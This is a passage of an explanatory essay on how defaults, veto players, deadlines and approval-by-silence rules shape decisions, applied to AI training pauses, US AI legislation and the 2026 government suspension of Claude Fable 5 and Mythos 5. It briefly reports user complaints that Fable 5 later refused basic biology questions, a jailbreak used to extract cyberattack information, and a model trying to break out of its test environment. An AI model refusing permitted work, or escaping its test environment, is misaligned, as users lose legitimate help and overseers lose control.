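Officials and companies leave defaults in place, and the law may give them good reasons to prefer inaction. Ritov and Baron contrast two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine occasionally caused polio, and courts held its maker liable. The Salk vaccine was less safe overall because it sometimes failed to prevent the disease, but nobody had sued its maker. Ritov and Baron also describe an argument against "seeding" hurricanes (treating clouds with chemicals to weaken the storm). The argument is that even if seeding reduced the total damage, it would shift some of it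 to different people, and officials would be responsible to those people.

An executive may have a sound reason to do nothing if she expects to be sued for what she does but not for what she allows. If she is right about the lawsuits, training her to recognise omission bias won't help much. The company would have to change what it holds her responsible for, for example by recording the same people's names whether they decide to continue or to stop.

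### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something is asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they oppose both changes, they should explain why the present level is about right. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people don't want to enhance but wouldn't want to lower either.

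The committee could apply the test to a six-week pause in training. A member who opposes starting the pause should imagine that the company has already paused, with six weeks left, and ask whether she would vote to resume today. If so, her view is consistent. If she would let the pause continue, she seems to prefer whatever is already happening.

Someone who opposes both starting a pause and ending one may have a good reason, since switching has its own costs. Let *V* be how much more she values six weeks of pause than six weeks of training, *a* the cost of starting a pause and *b* the cost of ending one. She should oppose starting a pause if *V* is less than *a* and oppose ending one if *V* is greater than −*b*, so she can consistently oppose both if *V* is between −*b* and *a*. If starting costs $2 million and ending costs $1 million, that range is −$1 million to $2 million. But if she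 thinks a pause would be a $50 million mistake, switching costs can't justify leaving one in place.

An existing pause may also be evidence that somebody saw a danger, or the company may have promised regulators that it would last. These are fair reasons to treat the two cases differently. Money already spent on the run is not a fair reason, because neither decision can recover it. Supporters of an existing pause should apply the same test and ask whether they would start it today.

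Bostrom and Ord add a second version in which an outside event makes the first change. For the committee, that event could be a power cut that stops the run on Friday. When the power returns on Monday, somebody has to decide whether to restart the run. If the members who opposed a halt last week are now content to leave the computers off, they should say what they have learned since.

### Doing nothing can mean stopping or continuing

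Omission bias doesn't consistently favour caution or speed in AI, because the result of doing nothing depends on the rules and on how far the work has got.

| Situation | If nobody acts | To get the opposite, someone must |
|---|---|---|
| A run is under way with no renewal rule | Training continues | Order a stop |
| A run needs fresh permission every Friday | Training stops | Sign a renewal |
| A finished model is unreleased | It stays unreleased | Approve the release |
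| A model is already public | It stays available | Withdraw it |
| A pause has an end date | Work resumes | Extend the pause |
| A pause has no end date | The halt continues | Lift the pause |

A member who dislikes causing harm by her own action would lean towards training in one of the first two rows and towards stopping in the other, even though the model could be identical in both. Wording can have a similar effect even if the rules stay the same. "Let it finish" makes continuing sound passive, although engineers are feeding the run electricity and data all weekend, and "hold off for now" does the same for stopping, although somebody has to shut the run down.

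Competition can also make people feel that they aren't responsible. Ritov and Baron's students were more willing to accept deaths from the vaccine when the same children would have died anyway. Executives may similarly feel less responsible for a dangerous model if they believe a rival would soon build one like it. That belief could be true, but it is also convenient, and the rival's executives may be telling themselves the same thing.

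A committee can check for these effects by asking each member in writing, before the discussion starts, "Should we order this run to stop?" and "Should we authorise it for another week?" Five people are too few to measure a bias, but anyone who answers no to both should explain how the two answers fit together.

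## Veto players and the uses of delay

A committee without any of these biases could still leave a default in place. Changing it may require the consent of people who want different things, and some of them may gain by waiting. Political scientists and economists have studied both problems, mostly in governments, where the stalled decision is usually a law or a budget.

### Why more vetoes leave fewer options

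A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) uses the idea to compare different kinds of government. A British-style government has one veto player, the ruling party. In a coalition, several parties can each block a change, and in the United States the veto players are the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president.

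Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply and as their aims move apart. In a simple illustration, AI safeguards range from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest possible). The current level is 2, and each veto player accepts any new level at least as close to their ideal as 2 is.

| Ideal levels of the veto players | New levels that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 2, up to 8 |
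| 5 and 4 | Above 2, up to 6 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | Above 2, up to 4 |
| 5, 4, 3 and 1 | None |

The fourth player blocks everything because she wants to move policy the other way. If two veto players' ideals lie on opposite sides of the current policy, no change can satisfy both. But a newcomer whose ideal was 6 would not have changed any row, since she would accept everything the others accept, so counting the vetoes isn't enough. Tsebelis adds that a united party is a greater obstacle than a divided one, where a proposer may need to win over only some of the members.

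Real negotiations rarely concern a single issue, so people can trade concessions. An executive who dislikes stricter safeguards might accept them in return for more computers.

### How the default shapes the deal

When several policies could replace the current one, which one is chosen may depend on who writes the proposal. The safety committee's chair used this power to get a longer training run. Romer and Rosenthal's model of this power also applies to choosing a level of safeguards. Suppose the deciding voter wants level 5, and the proposer wants level 9 and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

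| Default if the offer fails | Levels the deciding voter accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | Only 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 |

With a default of 0, the voter would accept as much as 10, so the proposer asks for 9, the outcome he wants, and gets it. With a default of 4, he gets only 6. The default of 0 therefore raises the outcome by three points, even though it never takes effect.

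If a lobbyist who wants a level of 1 writes the proposal instead, a weak default helps him too. When the default is 0, the deciding voter accepts 1 because it is slightly better than nothing. When the default is 4, she rejects anything lower and the level stays at 4. A default close to what she wants protects her from whoever writes the proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the problem with the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also warned in 1978 that plans to make federal programmes start from zero every five years could backfire. If Congress was unwilling to lose a programme, the agency that ran it could use the threat of a zero budget to ask for more money.

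A change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a test of the theory. The amount that a school district could raise without a vote depended on its finances in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Then, from 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts keep at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected a new budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. The study covers only one state and one kind of spending, and two of the researchers had invented the theory, but because the rules changed, it is better evidence than a comparison of districts that had always differed.

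### Waiting for the other side to give in

The agenda-setter model has a single vote and no delay. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) models why governments put off closing budget deficits that everyone agrees they must close. It treats the delay as a war of attrition, a term from biology for a fight in which each of two animals hopes the other will leave first. Opposing groups agree that taxes must rise, but each wants the other to pay most of the increase.

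Suppose the heads of research and security at an AI company agree that a model needs $10 million of extra protection, but each wants the money to come from the other's budget. Neither knows how much the delay costs the other. If waiting costs the head of research $1 million a week, she should hold out as long as she sees more than a 10% chance that he will give in that week, because a 10% chance of saving $10 million is worth $1 million.

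The default determines who can more easily wait when, for example, a research lead and a security lead disagree about whether to continue training a model. If training stops until they agree, her researchers sit idle while he loses perhaps $100,000 a week, so he can hold out until the chance that she will give in falls to 1%. If training continues, she loses almost nothing, while he has to guard a poorly protected model around the clock. They could therefore reach opposite settlements under different defaults.

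Delay makes sense only if both sides are uncertain about who will give in first. If the head of research knew it would be her, she would give in at once and avoid the losses from waiting. Each week that her opponent holds out, she learns that he is tougher than she had hoped, until holding out is no longer worth it.

Alesina and Drazen call France in the early 1920s a textbook case. In 1922 its finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted taxes that fell mostly on the poor, socialists wanted a tax on capital, and both opposed him. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and speculators bet against the franc. The programme that finally succeeded in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924 and put most of the burden on the working class. In Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, the deficit closed much sooner. Alesina and Drazen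 chose these cases to motivate their model, so they aren't an independent test of it.

In the model, the dispute ends sooner when waiting hurts more. Anything that makes the delay easier to live with, such as linking payments to inflation, is likely to prolong the dispute. This is a drawback of degraded modes in AI. If training continues without internet access while the two heads argue, the AI can do less harm, but the head of research also has less reason to settle. Judging by the model, a better remedy is to share the burden equally. If the two heads had agreed to this in advance, neither would gain by waiting, and they would settle immediately.

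A deadline changes the calculation by limiting how long anyone can wait. Williams (1983) found that 70% of the court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements in bargaining experiments also bunched just before the deadline, and that this bunching was more consistent than other features of the results. A party that concedes early gives up the chance that the other side will concede first. Whoever makes the last offer can also present it as take-it-or-leave-it, the same power Romer and Rosenthal's official has.

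Some negotiators wait too long. Another experiment, *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, found that people under more time pressure made similar opening offers and concessions, but more often failed to agree and less often split the money equally. The failures rose most among pairs whose opening offers were further apart. An AI company that gives a divided committee an hour instead of a week may get an answer sooner, but it also makes the default more likely to take effect.

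### Do painful defaults force agreement?

If no one can accept the default outcome, everyone has a reason to settle. US state budgets are a good test of this because some state governments must shut down when the budget is late, while others can keep operating. *Late budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012) found that 23% of state budgets from 1988 to 2007 were late, mainly because of changing economic conditions and divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the governor's office. According to Good Authority's *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, many of these budgets were seriously late.

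Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) argued that legislators compromise more readily when failure hurts them, and their tests on state budgets supported this. In the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, a researcher describes a study which found that, in states with shutdown rules, late budgets were no more common under divided government than under one-party control. He thinks legislators feared that voters would punish them for a shutdown. States choose their own rules, so those with shutdown rules may differ in other ways, and a punctual budget isn't necessarily a good one. Still, the result is what one would expect if painful defaults discourage delay.

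The federal government's experience is much less encouraging. Reynolds's timeline of budget fights under President Obama describes how Republicans used the legal limit on government borrowing to demand spending cuts, which led to the Budget Control Act of 2011. The act gave a committee of 12 members of Congress until that November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would fall equally on defence and domestic spending. The act's designers made these cuts deliberately crude, expecting both parties to do almost anything to avoid them. The committee failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013.

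Both parties disliked the sequester, but neither disliked it enough to accept the other's terms on taxes and benefits. The cuts were also more than a year away when the committee gave up, so members could still hope to cancel them later. A painful default produces agreement only if it is close enough to matter and each side finds it worse than the best deal on offer.

The US federal shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days, the longest in the country's history, and ended on 12 November, according to Brown Political Review's *Your Government Ran Into a Problem and Needs to Restart* (2026). Eight senators from the Democratic side voted with the Republicans without getting the extension of health insurance subsidies that their party had been holding out for. The hardship it caused helped end the dispute, but only after six weeks, and it didn't deter another partial shutdown, which was under way by late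 February 2026.

Not all of these failures are accidents. *The Annual Appropriations Dance*, from Georgetown's Government Affairs Institute, argues that congressional leaders choose to miss their funding deadlines. Louk and Gamage compare modern budget talks to a game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve, and they think voters have limited power to discipline the players. Their view is less optimistic than the explanation for the state budgets.

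The shutdown default is fairly recent. *Why America's Government Shutdowns Exist and How to End Them* traces it to a single legal memo and notes that in other democracies a failed budget may lead to new elections or leave funding in place automatically. But a default that lets money lapse can be useful. According to Good Authority's *Government shutdowns are the worst kind of budgetary reversion*, England's Parliament gained power over the Crown because the Crown's spending authority expired every year, so the Crown had to return to Parliament and bargain.

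Who suffers from a default outcome may matter more than how painful it is. Volcker Alliance's *Fuss Budgeting* suggests legislators could lose their pay or access to campaign funds for each day a budget is late. Members of Congress are currently paid during a shutdown, while their staff are not. California has docked legislators' pay for late budgets since voters approved the penalty in 2010, and its budgets have generally been on time. But the same measure cut the vote required to pass a budget from two-thirds to a simple majority, so it is hard to know how much the pay penalty contributed.

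### AI laws after the 2026 elections

The deadlock over AI legislation in the United States combines all of these problems. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for slower AI development, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a vote by refusing to end debate. If all 56 Democrats support the bill, it needs four Republican votes, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable.

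President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, can then veto it. To override him, supporters need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everybody votes, including at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this would be hard unless there were another shocking AI incident or Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use.

Some measures have more support. He sees likely majorities in both parties for protecting models from theft and tightening controls on exports to China, and possibly for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report AI incidents to Congress. Congress can also hold hearings without the president's signature, and the Senate can refuse to confirm presidential nominees.

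Legislators could attach other AI measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill. In the agenda-setter model, this worsens the president's default outcome. If he vetoes a separate AI bill, AI stays unregulated, as he wants, but if he vetoes the defence bill, he also loses the defence budget. However, members of Congress would lose the defence budget too, and after the 2025 shutdown neither side should assume that the other will give in quickly. The addition Wiblin considers most obvious, more money for the federal body likely to regulate AI, is modest.

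For now, the default is that companies keep developing AI under their own policies and whatever laws the states have passed. This favours anyone who wants to train models with few federal limits, because they get that by waiting. It suits a company less if it has slowed down voluntarily and its rivals are catching up. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He also backed four California bills and hoped that similar state laws would become a national baseline that Congress could later adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism".

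State laws change the bargaining in Washington because they move the default. In an invented example, the president wants safeguards at level 1 and the deciding members of Congress want level 5. If the states have done nothing, the default is 0 and the president will accept at most 2. If state laws have already raised the default to 3, he will veto anything stricter and Congress will reject anything weaker, so the default stays in place. Deadlock then leaves stronger safeguards than a deal would have without the state laws. This assumes that courts uphold those laws and that they apply to the main developers.

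This is also why it matters whether a federal law overrides state ones. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports criticism of Anthropic by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that works on AI law. He said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. A company that wants weak rules could prefer such a bill to the present default, but prefer the default to a strict bill.

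Supporters of regulation also disagree with one another. On 30 November, Amodei proposed giving the government power to block unsafe models and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Common Dreams quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project who fear that Amodei's approach would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

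People who want a ban may oppose a waiting period even if they think it is better than nothing, because today's law becomes the default in tomorrow's negotiations. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, showed mathematically that this can make people with very similar aims behave as if they strongly disagreed. If circumstances may change, each worries about getting stuck with a policy that suits the other better. Campaigners may fear that a weak law will reduce the pressure on Congress, and companies may fear that a temporary restriction will be hard to remove.

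### The case for many veto players

Vetoes also stop bad proposals. Wiblin expects that after a severe AI accident, legislators who know little about the subject would dominate the debate, and that the public might welcome almost any interference with AI companies. A law written under those conditions could ban useful safety research or cut hospitals off from a model they rely on. A second chamber or a president might at least make the law's supporters explain it. Vetoes also make good safeguards hard to repeal once they are in force.

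The benefit is easy to calculate if the veto players judge independently. Suppose each approves 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones.

| Veto players | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

The second veto player gives most of the protection. Going from three to five stops only another 2.5% of the bad proposals and also blocks about another 14% of the good ones. The real benefit is probably smaller, because veto players can all miss the same bad proposal.

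Tsebelis (2002) says in *Veto Players* that he isn't trying to show which institutions are better. Whether vetoes make AI safer depends on which decisions they can block. A veto over starting a training run can prevent a reckless run, but a veto over stopping can keep a reckless run going, so a company that adds a veto for safety needs to check which kind it has created.

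## Rules that count silence as a yes or a no

When legislators can't agree, the current law stays in force. The officials who apply that law to individual cases can also stall, and many laws specify what happens if they never answer. Under prior approval, an applicant has to wait for a yes, so silence counts as a no. Under deemed approval, the applicant may go ahead if a deadline passes without a refusal.

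American drug law counts silence as a yes for testing a drug and as a no for selling it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may start testing 30 days after the FDA receives them, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, however long that takes.

The difference makes sense because a first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people under medical supervision, while a drug on sale may reach millions. Suppose officials haven't finished a review. Let *d* be the chance that the product is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, and *L* the loss from holding back a safe product. Silence should count as a no if *dH* is greater than (1 − *d*)*L*. If *H* is $50 billion and *L* is $100 million, silence should count as a no when *d* is above about 0.2%. If *H*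 is only $50 million, *d* has to be above about 67%.

This calculation assumes that the same reviews would stall under either rule, but the rule changes how people behave. Until 1962, American law also applied deemed approval to new drugs, so a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed it, doubted the safety evidence but couldn't show that the drug was dangerous, so she repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Congress then required the FDA to approve new drugs before companies could sell them.

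Kelsey's persistence kept the drug off the market, but a busier or more timid official might have let the 60 days run out. A rule that counts silence as approval puts an official who has doubts but no proof at a disadvantage, and people testing a new AI model are usually in that position.

Under a clinical hold, silence from the FDA changes from a yes to a no. Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, the agency is supposed to reply within 30 days. If it misses that deadline, the trial still can't restart until it replies.

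### Mergers on a clock

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify two government agencies and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency responds, the companies may complete the deal. An agency that wants more time can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have supplied them. An agency has to go to court to block the merger.

If antitrust agencies stay silent through a merger's waiting period, the companies can complete the deal, but the agencies can still sue later. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020. The commission lost in 2025, after the company had spent five years defending the deal.

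The European Union gives companies more certainty. They can't complete a large merger until the European Commission, the EU's executive, clears it, but the law treats the deal as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review, or 35 in some cases, and normally another 90 for an in-depth investigation, which it can extend to 125. It can pause the deadline if the companies don't hand over information it has requested, so they can't get approval by withholding it.

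Both systems let reviewers extend the deadline, but only if they act to do so. An AI review with a fixed deadline would need a similar rule, because a developer that controls access to its model could otherwise use up the time by answering questions slowly.

### Reversing the vote

A group can change its default by changing the question it votes on, even if the voters stay the same. Until 1995, a ruling in an international trade dispute took effect only if all the member governments agreed to adopt it, so the loser could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded that year, members adopt a ruling within 60 days unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it. Trade lawyers call this negative consensus. Rejection is almost impossible because the winner would have to agree to it.

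But appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body still needs every member government's agreement. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needs to hear a case. Despite the reversed vote, a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it, because the ruling doesn't take effect while the appeal is pending and the body can't meet to hear it.

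The United Nations Security Council used the same idea against Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any country still in the deal could report that Iran had seriously broken its promises. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions off. If it didn't, the sanctions would return, or "snap back", into force.

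UN Security Council resolutions need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions but not a snapback, which needed no vote. Britain, France and the United States could each veto the resolution needed to prevent the snapback.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany report Iran | The 30 days begin |
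| 19 September | Vote to keep the sanctions off | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | Vote on a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 28 September | The 30 days end | The sanctions return |

Neither proposal came near nine votes, so the Western members didn't need to use their vetoes. Russia and China said the process was invalid and that the sanctions had no legal force. The United States had already tried to trigger a snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but almost all the other members said it no longer had the right to do so.

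A company could write a snapback rule for its own safety committee. For example, any two members could stop a training run unless a majority voted within 48 hours to continue it. Under that rule, the two-two split on Friday would have stopped the run. The rule would have to specify who may invoke it and how often, since two members who disliked the project could otherwise use it every week.

### What deadlines do to decisions

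A deadline can influence a decision even if missing it has no legal effect. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. Missing a target doesn't lead to automatic approval of the drug, but it embarrasses the agency, which relies on Congress to renew the fees.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with similar drugs approved at other times. They had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

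FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they found no reliable link after correcting them. The researchers corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. The original odds are unreliable, but approvals clearly bunch just before the deadline. The safety link is plausible, though difficult applications may also take longer and lead to more safety problems whatever the deadline.

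If a deadline with no legal effect can do this, one that releases the product automatically could put more pressure on reviewers. An AI reviewer with half-finished tests on day 29 would have to object to the model on weak evidence or allow its release. Kelsey could ask for more data, but a rule that allows at most one extension would soon remove that option.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

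On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was widely available, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was mostly restricted to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. No federal law required the government's permission, so both models stayed available when the government said nothing.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no grace period. The company withdrew both models the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from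 the Commerce Department.

The department used its power over exports, which normally covers goods and technology that leave the country. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply in Anthropic's own offices. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The department can also act quickly, because the law behind most of its export controls exempts those controls from the usual public consultation and most court review.

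Americans lost access too, although the order didn't mention them. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It had no quick way to tell which users the order covered, because an account doesn't reliably show its user's nationality and many requests reach a model through another company's software or an automated agent. Greenberg Traurig warned that a business could breach the controls if its systems passed a foreign employee's request to the model without anybody noticing.

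The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and that applying this standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The government hasn't published its evidence, so most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which lost its product.

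Anthropic didn't oppose the government having such a power. Two days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for a law that would let the government block or reverse dangerous releases, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company objected that this order came with no transparent process and no technical findings.

From that Friday evening, the models stayed off as long as the government was silent, much as a drug trial stays paused after a clinical hold. Anthropic needed someone in Washington to approve turning them back on. It was losing business every day while the government lost comparatively little, so in this war of attrition the company had more reason to settle. It could not easily wait for Congress to write the process it wanted.

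The first approval came on 26 June and covered only Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the recipients as select government organisations, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day.

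In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on rules for testing its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and handled code less well. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. If the department takes no further action, the models now stay available, subject to those conditions.

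### What silence means for a new AI model

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models "for a period of up to 30 days" before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval.

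The order limits early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for the government to answer. If the government says nothing, the developer may go ahead. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The length of the period affects how much testing the government can do, but because the scheme is voluntary, silence would not have counted as a refusal under any of these limits.

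The rules may be stricter in practice than as written. According to Sobhan, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June and delayed the full launch at the government's request. Fable 5 had just disappeared, so OpenAI had good reason to wait for a clear yes even if the law didn't require one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as a licensing system in effect.

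The White House framework for testing AI models is hard to check because its detailed rules are secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they cover only closed models (ones whose files the developer keeps to itself) and restrict employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. Several officials take part rather than one office, and nobody outside the process knows whether one of them can hold a model back if they disagree. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that after a lawsuit, the administration agreed in September to release documents about the framework but then declined to produce the key ones.

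Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules in two bills that treat government silence in opposite ways. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, so silence would block the release.

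Under the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October, the government would need a judge's order to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the order would require imminent harm involving more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Independent evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it. This deadline would apply only to the report, and the model would stay available until the judge ruled. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

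| Rule | Clock | If the government doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, with no deadline for a decision | The developer may release the model |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The model waits for approval | The model stays unreleased |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent danger | The model stays available |
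| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Two weeks for the developer to notify the Commission | The developer may release the model |
| EU AI Act, real-world tests of some high-risk systems | 30 days | The test may usually start |

The effect of the American AI Security Act would depend on how many reviews the NSA's staff could finish. Suppose they can finish two a month and developers submit five models. Three models would then be released each month without a completed review, and that number would grow if submissions rose. With the same staff shortage, the MONITOR Act would leave models waiting in a queue, unreleased. It would also let an official who disliked a company leave its application unanswered without having to justify a refusal, although American courts can sometimes order an agency to stop delaying.

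A bill could avoid both problems by passing the decision to someone else when the first deadline expires. If the NSA ran out of time, for example, a named official could have seven days to publish a decision with reasons. The bill would still need a default outcome in case that official also missed the deadline.

The European Union's AI Act also lets developers release general-purpose models without government permission. A developer that trains one with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" of reaching that threshold, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. The release is allowed unless the Commission decides to stop it, which it can do later by asking the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

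The Act includes one rule much like the American rule for drug trials. A company needs approval from a national authority to test certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people before putting them on the market. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the law treats the test as approved, except in countries whose own law doesn't recognise approval by silence. In those countries, the company has to wait for an answer.

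## Pauses that expire and pauses that last until lifted

Most of the deadlines in the last section determine when something may begin. When work has already stopped, the default depends on who must act, and by when, for the pause to end.

An expiring pause ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so people who want it to continue have to act before then. A standing pause lasts until someone lifts it, so people who want to resume have to act, but they have no deadline. Suppose the safety committee stopped its training run six weeks ago and today splits two to two again, with the fifth member away. Training resumes if the pause expires today, but remains stopped if it is a standing pause.

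A conditional pause ends when a specified condition is met, for example when the company can reliably detect a model trying to break out of its test environment. Somebody has to certify that the condition has been met. If the head of research can do it alone, the pause will last about as long as she wants. If all five committee members must agree, any one of them can prolong it. If the company assigned nobody to certify it, the decision will probably fall to whoever controls the computers.

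The certifier also needs to limit retesting. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, and any pass ends the pause. If the company fixes nothing and runs the test five times, the chance that the pause ends rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

### Emergency powers that lapse

Temporary government powers have often outlasted the emergency. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The government would gain extra powers after an attack, but would keep them only while a growing share of the legislature voted to renew them.

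| Period | Who must agree | Who can end the powers by voting no |
|---|---|---|
| About a week, until the legislature can act | The president alone | Nobody yet |
| The next two months | A majority | Half the legislators |
| Two more months | 60% | Just over 40% |
| Two more months | 70% | Just over 30% |
| Every two months after that | 80% | Just over 20% |

Legislators are afraid to oppose emergency powers soon after an attack because voters may blame them for the next one. Under Ackerman's rules, most of them never have to, since after about six months a fifth of the legislature can end the powers. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%.

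A company could use the same steps for a pause, but a small committee can't follow them exactly. With five members, a majority and 60% both mean three votes, and 70% and 80% both mean four. The choice of what lapses matters more. Under Ackerman's scheme, a lapse returns a country to ordinary government, which he considers safer in the long run. If a pause in training needs growing majorities to continue, a lapse returns the company to training, which may be more dangerous. A committee worried about a model could instead let permission to train expire unless renewed, and require more votes for each renewal as the model becomes more capable.

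Emergencies declared under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976 also expire, but they are much easier to renew. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president notifies Congress that it will continue. President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. By 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force.

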